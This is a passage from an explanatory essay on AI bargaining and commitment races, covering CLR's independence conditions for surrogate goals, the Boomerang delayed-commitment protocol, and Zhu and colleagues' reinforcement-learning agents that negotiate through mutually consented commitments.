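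Reducing the loss from a failed negotiation can also encourage higher demands. Suppose the agent accepts a demand for 60 five times in six, and both sides agree that a refusal will leave each of them with 20 instead of nothing. The stranger now expects about 53 from demanding 60, which makes the demand worthwhile again. The agent could deter it by accepting just under three times in four. It would then average about 35, slightly more than the 33 it got before, but it would no longer be bargaining as it did originally.

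CLR is considering two conditions to rule out such effects. *Participation independence* requires an agent to demand the same amount as it would if its counterpart had declined the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the counterpart would decline. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have demanded 50% had it expected a refusal, meets the first condition but fails the second.

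Both kinds of safe Pareto improvement require the agent to bind itself. CLR suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Restraint helps by keeping those other commitments from coming first. But because timing may matter, CLR also warns that training against lock-in could delay useful commitments for too long. An agent that learned to avoid every binding step might put off adopting a surrogate goal until a stranger had already made a demand. Partly for this reason, CLR's planned evaluations test for clear reasoning failures and don't penalize commitment in general.

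If a stranger has locked in a demand for 60 and won't renegotiate, the agent gives its original response. If that response is to accept, adding a renegotiation program leaves the agent exactly as exploitable as before.

### A delay before commitments bind

A proposed protocol called Boomerang would make every agent wait, not just one trained for restraint. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and each commitment would bind only after a fixed period. Before the period ended, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and would reveal the decision afterwards. An agent could make its decision depend on another's only if its own commitment was due to bind later than the other's.

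Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken and the delay is one minute. Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps her commitment and he swerves. With the payoffs in the proposal, Bob loses 20 points instead of 100.

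An extra rule lets the earlier party make its decision depend on a later offer. Bob might propose that both drivers stop and that he publicly call Alice the braver driver and give her one point. Alice would then get 11 points instead of 10, and Bob would lose only 1.

The protocol prevents collapse better than it prevents capitulation. If a stranger registers a demand for 60 before the agent registers its own demand for 60, the agent has every reason to withdraw and take 40. The delay gives the agent time to think, but the stranger still gains by registering first. An agent trained to deliberate before committing would usually register second.

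CLR's warning that revocable demands invite higher ones also applies here. If the stranger knows that the agent will withdraw any conflicting demand and accept what is left, the stranger can demand 95. The agent could protect itself by withdrawing its own demand but accepting the stranger's only at the calibrated rate, which is just under 53% for a demand of 95. As before, the stranger would need to know this in advance.

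A delay doesn't help if the stranger commits itself outside the system. The proposal therefore depends on outside commitments being harder to make or less credible, which might happen if most important parties already use the system and penalize those who go around it. A stranger could also use the system but announce its decision early, relying on a trusted intermediary to submit the sealed version.

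### Commitments that need everyone's consent

Another way to stop one side from locking in a demand is to make commitments bind only when all sides agree. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained reinforcement-learning agents to use such a system. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all agents commit, they must carry out the plan; otherwise, each agent chooses its own action freely.

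The agents pursued only their own rewards, but each learned how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit. In one version of the method, training also penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and they defected when they failed to reach an agreement. Standard independent learners ended up defecting every time. The new agents also learned to cooperate in a game on a row of squares, where each step forward earned a player 1 point and took 2 from the other. In a public goods game with up to ten players, they agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

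A fourth game shows why the length of a commitment matters. If the two players choose different actions, one gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. No single-round agreement can benefit both players, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which earns each player an average of half a point per round.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a partner that always proposes to defect. The learned policies reject a plan in which the agent cooperates while the partner defects, and the agent then defects too. The researchers present this as robustness against malicious partners. However, defecting is the agent's best reply to a defector, since it loses 2 points instead of 3, so rejecting the plan requires no sacrifice. The same policies also accept plans in which the agent defects while its partner cooperates. The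 agent has not learned any preference for fairness, and this exploitation is prevented because the partner must also consent to the plan.

In this system, a stranger cannot lock in 60 on its own. But a stranger that had bound itself elsewhere could still propose a plan giving it 60 and the agent 40. If the agent rejected the plan, neither side would be bound by it, but the stranger would still be bound by its earlier commitment. The agent would again have to choose between taking 40 and getting nothing.
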